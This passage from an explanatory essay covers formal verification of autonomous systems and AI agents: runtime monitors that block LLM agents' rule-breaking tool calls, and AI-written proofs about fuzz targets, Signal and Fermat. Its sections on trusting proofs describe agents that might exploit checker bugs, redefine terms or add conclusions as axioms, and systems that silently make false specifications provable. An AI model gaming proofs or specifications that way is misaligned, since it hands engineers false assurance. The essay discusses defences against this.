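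This could handle failures that nobody foresaw, but it gives up the main advantage of Simplex, because engineers cannot verify a controller that does not exist yet. Kohn said he and his colleagues were working on ways to verify such designs almost in real time.

Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, proposed making the part of a system that makes decisions small enough to verify. Complex modules would still handle planning and motion, but a separate *rational agent* would choose among the plans they produce. The agent has explicit beliefs, goals and rules, so a model checker can explore every choice it might make. The checker can show, for example, that an aircraft's agent always turns right if it believes another aircraft is approaching head-on. The belief may be wrong, so the proof covers the agent's decisions but not their results.

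In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser that an agent's rules stay fairly easy to read as their number grows, but proofs about them become impractical. He hoped that 1,000 rules, or even 100, could replace a network with 100,000 nodes. He also noticed that some roboticists were adding a "governor" to assess each action before a robot carried it out.

### Checking what AI agents do

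Agents built on language models leave the high-level decisions to a large network, the opposite of what Fisher proposed, so several research groups have added their own governors. These agents act by calling *tools*, programs that might cancel a booking or send a payment. Developers often just include the company's policy in the model's instructions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that many tools accept any correctly formatted request, so an agent can break the policy without causing a noticeable error.

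*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. If an agent tries to make a payment above a certain amount, for example, a rule can require the user's confirmation. More recent systems can also check an action against everything the agent has done before. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, write an airline's rule that an agent must check for flown flights before cancelling a booking roughly as

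for every call c to Cancel, there is a call c′ to NoFlown such that c′ comes before c, c′ and c concern the same booking, and c′ returned "true"

Their rules can also require information to come from a particular source, so that an agent takes the amount of a refund from the booking record instead of inventing it. Soteria applies the rules twice:

1. The model writes a plan, in the form of a flowchart of tool calls and conditions.
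2. The verifier Dafny checks every path through the plan. If a path could break a rule or get stuck, the model receives an explanation and tries again.
3. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. This protects against an agent that departs from its plan, or a plan that Dafny could not fully verify.
4. After a blocked call, the agent looks for another route in the plan.

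On 207 tasks with four language models, agents using Soteria never broke a rule, while the best rival method complied 93% of the time. The Soteria agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as agents using the best alternatives.

Other systems have produced similar results. On a customer-service benchmark, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without *LEANGUARD* (2026) and none with it, and their task success rate did not change significantly. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies its rules while the model is still generating a call, and also achieved 100% compliance. Kekatos et al. (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, combine monitors for location, history and message content. They found violations in most missions without the monitors and none with them. After a refusal,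 agents still reached an acceptable outcome four times out of five.

Soteria and LEANGUARD measure compliance with the same rules that their monitors enforce, so their perfect scores mainly show that the monitors work. A monitor could achieve full compliance by blocking everything, so the results for completed tasks are more informative.

A monitor also cannot show that its rules express the policy correctly. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that writing rules by hand moves the bottleneck from the model to the person who writes them. In Soteria, a language model drafts the rules, and people then compare them with the policy clause by clause. *Tether* (2026) proves properties of the rules themselves. For a policy with 24 rules, a language model wrote a proof that the rules keep secret data from reaching the agent, however many actions it takes, and Lean checked the proof.

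Rules about tool calls can require an agent to look up a booking before refunding it, but they cannot stop it from misleading a customer in conversation. Current benchmarks may also be too simple to show whether elaborate rules are worthwhile. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that existing collections of agent behaviour mostly do not record approvals or times, so rules about the order of events did no better than a search for risky keywords.

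### Weaknesses of a safety layer

A safety layer is also a component that can interact with the rest of the system. Obstacle avoidance in the van Alice helped cause its failure by braking in the middle of an intersection. The Simplex rule would have prohibited braking as a fallback there, because a van stopped across a lane of traffic is not safe, but only if the designers had included oncoming traffic in their definition of safety.

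The designers of Auto GCAS dealt with this problem by ranking their requirements. The system must first do no harm, then not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. It therefore does not take over during landing or refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against adding a safety layer if a simple controller could do the whole job, because the layer adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers.

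A car can usually stop, but some systems, such as an aeroplane in flight, have no obvious safe state. Designers can instead use a repeating path, such as a circle at a safe height or a spacecraft's orbit. Such fallbacks work less well in traffic, where other people also need the space. When traffic signals went dark in San Francisco, Waymo's cars waited for confirmation, which was cautious for each car but blocked streets when many did it. An AI agent can usually refuse to act, but refusing halfway through a task may leave a customer with a cancelled flight and no replacement. Soteria checks the whole plan in advance partly for this reason. If no safe option remains, a controller can at best try to limit the damage.

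A monitor also depends on accurate information. Auto GCAS uses GPS and a stored terrain map, according to AFRL, so it cannot avoid a hill that is missing from the map. Designers add checks for sensors that stop responding or report impossible values. They can also have the monitor check every state the system might be in, given the possible errors, and act if any of those states is dangerous. Neither measure helps with a believable reading that is wrong by more than the designers allowed for.

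Extra caution reduces performance, and it can also reduce safety if people respond by disabling the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on their reactions, the designers decided the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. Pilots can also choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, which gives them less protection.

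A fallback controller that can recover from more situations can reduce this drawback, because it does not have to take over as early. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a method for designing fallback controllers with the largest possible safe region. The method applies only to systems whose motion follows linear equations, which excludes many vehicles.

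## Has AI that writes proofs removed the barrier?

AI has removed much of the labour of writing proofs about programs, but people still have to decide what the proofs should show. In autumn 2026, AI agents proved security properties of widely used software, with proofs far too long for anyone to read. That software has fairly clear requirements, and its surroundings are mostly a processor and an operating system, which engineers can model in detail. A car on a public road lacks such clear requirements, and engineers cannot model its surroundings in as much detail.

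### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. For each library, programmers write one or more *entry points*, small programs that accept any string of bytes and pass it to the library.

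An entry point already contains most of a theorem. A fuzzer checks that the program survives some inputs, and a proof would show that it survives all of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved statements of roughly this form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally when it runs on x

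EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the entry points belong to 123 libraries. A program that exits normally does not crash, fail an assertion (a check that programmers put in the code) or make a memory-safety error, such as reading beyond the end of a list. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny sample.

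The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Tom Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point.

Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Suppose a program fails only when eight particular bytes have one particular value. A fuzzer that tried a billion random values a second would typically need centuries to find the bug. Real fuzzers choose inputs more cleverly, so not every rare bug is this hard for them to find. A proof isn't complete until it covers the case that triggers the bug, and the step where the proof fails shows where to look.

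The same requirement works for every library, so nobody had to specify what each one is supposed to do. This makes the method easy to extend, but the theorems don't show that a library does its job. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy them. Astrée had proved a similar property of Airbus flight software, but only after engineers tuned Astrée to programs that followed strict rules that open-source libraries don't follow.

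The theorems hold for single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. The proofs are about the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But most phones and PCs use other processors, so they run differently compiled versions that the proofs do not cover. Restricting programs to one thread also avoids the interleavings that make concurrent programs so hard to check.

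### Proving that Signal keeps its secrets

A program that never crashes can still leak secrets, and ruling out leaks is harder than ruling out crashes. Google DeepMind took on this problem for the messaging service Signal, in a project that Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*.

The Signal protocol is a set of rules by which two devices agree on encryption keys and keep replacing them. Researchers had already verified parts of it without AI, but a program can implement a sound protocol badly, for instance by leaving out a check. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, present the first proofs that connect such a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Their system works in four stages:

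1. *Specification.* An agent writes a precise statement in Lean of what the code must do, with guidance from people.
2. *Machine model.* A mathematical description defines what each instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processor design.
3. *Proof.* A team of agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. *Gatekeeping.* The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, confirms that it proves the approved specification.

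*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that people reviewed every specification and that the whole project took four weeks. The agents proved ten theorems, which cover these properties:

- *Handshake secrecy.* An eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- *Authentication.* A message comes from the person it appears to come from.
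- *Forward secrecy.* Someone who steals a key cannot use it to read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security.* If an attacker breaks into a device and then loses access, later messages become secret again.

Signal achieves the last two with a *ratchet*. It calculates each new key from the old one using a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, so a stolen key does not reveal earlier keys. It also regularly mixes in fresh random values, so a stolen key soon stops working. A programmer could defeat the scheme without changing the protocol by keeping an old key in memory too long, so a proof about the code is worth having.

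The researchers used two kinds of proof. A *symbolic* proof assumes that encryption can't be broken without the right key, and covers everything an attacker could do by intercepting, copying and rearranging messages. A *computational* proof treats the attacker as a program with limited time and shows that its chance of success is tiny if the underlying ciphers are strong. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, while a separate symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer.

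The team also restored two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, each in a separate test copy. For each copy, the system proved that the program violated a security theorem. This is better evidence than a failure to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents stopped too early. It also shows that the specification is strict enough to exclude at least two real mistakes, though two is a small sample.

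The agents verified a small command-line program, not the Signal app itself. The program uses libsignal, Signal's core library, to start one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. The proof excludes group chats, key creation, use across several devices, and leaks through timing (the kind Spectre exploited) or power consumption. The researchers expect the results to apply to the phone apps only if they run the protocol code unchanged.

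### Less work than seL4, for different claims

These proofs are much longer than the one for the seL4 kernel, but each establishes something different:

| Software | What the proof establishes | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | The C code does only what a full specification of the kernel allows | 200,000 |
| 123 open-source libraries | 239 entry points exit normally on every input under 64 MB | 180 million |
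| Signal's one-to-one messaging | Ten theorems about secrecy and authentication | 6.5 million |

Line counts are therefore a poor measure of achievement. A proof about machine code needs many more small steps than a proof about C, and agents have little reason to keep proofs short.

Human effort is a better comparison. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. *AlphaProof Code* has nine authors, and if all nine worked full-time for the four weeks, they spent 36 person-weeks, or about 0.7 of a person-year. This comparison somewhat favours the AI system, because seL4's total includes building reusable tools, while the four weeks presumably exclude the development of Gemini. Computing also replaces some of the labour. Google described the method as computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software.

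A smaller project gives a more direct comparison. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described a proof about the part of the Move programming language that stops programs from misusing references to data. The proof took 27 working days with AI help, against an estimated five to six months without it. By that estimate, AI made the work roughly four or five times faster, but nobody did the proof without AI to check. The autumn projects relied much less on people to write the proofs, so AI probably sped them up more.

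### How agents keep track of a large proof

Long proofs have their own complexity barrier, because thousands of intermediate results depend on one another. Anthropic's agents faced this barrier when they tried to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task mathematicians had expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that several early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively.

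They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Tianyi Peng and colleagues at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which others, so that agents can choose what to prove next. It also stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so an agent can use another agent's theorem without reading the proof, much as an engineer can use a part by relying on its contract. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Peng gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to prove soon.

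No person could have kept 29,500 theorems in mind, so this is good evidence that AI systems can manage far more interactions than people can. They did so by dividing the work at clear boundaries rather than grasping the whole proof at once. Mathematics suits this method because a proved theorem, unlike Alice's modules, stays correct whatever happens elsewhere in the project.

Agents can also find invariants, as seL4's team had to. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole collections of verified code. One task is a blockchain program that keeps a running summary of a growing list of deposits. GPT-5.5 proved all 79 of the program's specifications and invented 99 helper theorems along the way. When the agent could not prove one fact in isolation, it combined five facts into a stronger claim and proved them together. People strengthen invariants in the same way, as in the proof about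 the two-worker protocol.

A team at Basis had agents try to write a verified compiler in Lean, but some necessary steps in the proofs remained unproved. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports a better result for a related task, in which parallel agents moved an existing verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. Those agents had a finished proof to follow, with its invariants already worked out, so the port is weaker evidence that agents can design such a proof themselves.

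### Trusting proofs that nobody reads

At a hundred lines an hour, one person would need more than 30 working years to read the Signal proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that nobody has to read it. It doesn't matter how much nonsense an AI system produces, because the proof checker will reject any invalid step and the system will have to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine carefully once and then use for every proof.

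People do have to read the trusted base, which for Signal includes about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. At the same speed, one reader would need about six and a half weeks, which is a lot of work but feasible. The agents had marked roughly 1% of the code for closer human attention. DeepMind has also published the proofs, so outsiders can run the checker.

The checker now has to be more robust than before. An honest user is very unlikely to exploit a bug in a proof assistant by accident, but developers reward AI agents for finished proofs, and an agent that makes millions of attempts might find a bug and exploit it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* makes the related argument that enthusiasm for AI-written proofs rests on a mistaken assumption that formal work is always good work.

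Most loopholes don't depend on a bug in the checker. An agent asked to prove that a motor's speed never exceeds a limit could redefine "speed" as zero, or add the conclusion as an axiom, and the checker would accept the result. Developers therefore use a tool called a comparator, which checks that the finished theorem matches an approved statement. Axiom, a company that verified parts of the cryptographic system OpenVM, adopted one to guard against such behaviour. Anthropic used a comparator on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

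Code outside the proof can fail too. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common program for compressing data. A jmason.ie post of the same title (2026) quotes the result that the verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs. The fuzzing still found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Proofs about compiled programs reduce this risk because they can cover the supporting code built into the program.

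### Proving the wrong statement

A comparator can confirm that an agent proved the approved statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. The two-worker protocol from the section on checking programs shows how small the difference can be. Each worker writes a numbered plan to a shared record, and the specification is:

once a worker has finished, the record holds *that* worker's plan or a newer one

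The original protocol violates this, as the model checker found. Now change one word:

once a worker has finished, the record holds *some* worker's plan or a newer one

The faulty protocol satisfies this version. Plan 1 belongs to A, so the record always holds some worker's plan once any worker has finished. Lean would accept the altered statement as correctly written, and an agent could prove it. A hurried reviewer might approve it.

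FaithformBench, which tests how faithfully AI systems translate statements into formal language, found them silently turning false statements into provable ones. This is dangerous because a false specification is often a sign of a real bug. An agent that changes the specification to make it provable gives the engineer a valid proof instead of a warning.

One defence is to test the specification on a program known to be faulty, as DeepMind did with Signal's old bugs. If the faulty program passes, the specification is too weak. This test would reveal the mistake at once if applied to the altered statement. But it detects only weaknesses related to known faults.

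The same problem affects models of systems. SysMoBench, a 2025 benchmark, gives an AI system the code of a concurrent or distributed program, such as the Raft implementation in the database etcd, and asks for a model of it in TLA+. It checks whether the TLA+ is valid and then whether it agrees with recorded runs of the program. AI systems produced valid TLA+ much more reliably than TLA+ that agreed with the code. A proof based on an inaccurate model could pass every check and still not apply to the program. Even agreement with recorded runs is only partial evidence that a model is accurate, because the recordings may miss a rare ordering of events.

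*AutoSpec* (2026) avoids this difficulty by working on the code itself, which it translates automatically from Rust into Lean. Its test set has 159 programs in nine areas of algorithms. People wrote the specification for each program by hand, which is feasible for a sorting routine but much harder for a large system whose owners disagree about what it should do.

Fermat's Last Theorem had no such problem, because its statement fits in one sentence, mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries, and Lean's standard library already contained a formal version. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, lists the tasks in building a formal theory: choosing the concepts, expressing them in Lean, dividing large theorems into smaller ones, proving those, and finding out why Lean rejects something. The Fermat project shows that AI can now do nearly all of this when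 the goal is fixed, but for most software, choosing the goal is part of the work.

That work can be valuable before anyone proves anything. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a rule for the Monad blockchain that is meant to ensure users can pay their transaction fees. The developers started modelling the rule in the proof assistant Rocq when they had only a written proposal, and they found a bug in the design within a few weeks. They later proved that the finished C++ function does the same as their model, which closed the gap that SysMoBench measures. AI could help with both steps, but somebody first had to decide that users should always be able to pay.

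### From programs to machines in the world

Proofs that were easy to produce would help with several of the failures that make large systems hard to trust, such as the one that disabled Amazon's DynamoDB. Amazon's account doesn't suggest that any of the programs involved crashed, so a theorem that they never crash could have been true without preventing the outage. But once somebody has written down that an old plan must never replace a newer one, finding the race condition is routine, and AI agents could check for it again after each change to the code. That would remove much of the effort that led companies to reserve full proofs for code that rarely changes.

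Agents could also look for requirements that nobody has written down. If a thousand agents shared the work of examining every group of four among Alice's 48 programs, spending a minute on each group, they would finish in a little over three hours. An engineer would need nearly a century. One of those groups would have contained the parts that failed together at the intersection, but the agents might not have recognised the danger. They would have needed a model of how the van turns as well as the code, and would probably have raised many false alarms about other groups.

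Some work from 2026 already applies AI to verifying autonomous systems. Examples include Tether's proof about an AI agent's rules and Vibecheck, the neural-network verifier built with Claude Code. The proofs concern something small and well defined, either a set of rules or a network with a precise numerical specification. They do not cover the agent's conversation with a customer or the network's ability to recognise a pedestrian.

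For the braking car, an AI system could easily find the invariant and prove that the car stops in time if its brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second squared. It could repeat the proof for a more realistic model with slopes, worn tyres and delays, which a person would find tedious. But it could not prove that the brakes achieve that deceleration on a wet road. Somebody has to measure that, and as Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985, a proof cannot show that the model includes everything that matters.

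AI can help with this too, by suggesting assumptions that engineers have missed or by comparing a model with records of millions of miles of driving. This provides evidence rather than proof, and it is limited by what the records contain. Before San Francisco's power cut, for example, AI agents could have verified a limit on the queue of requests from Waymo's cars, but the right limit depended on how many traffic signals might fail at once and how quickly people could respond.
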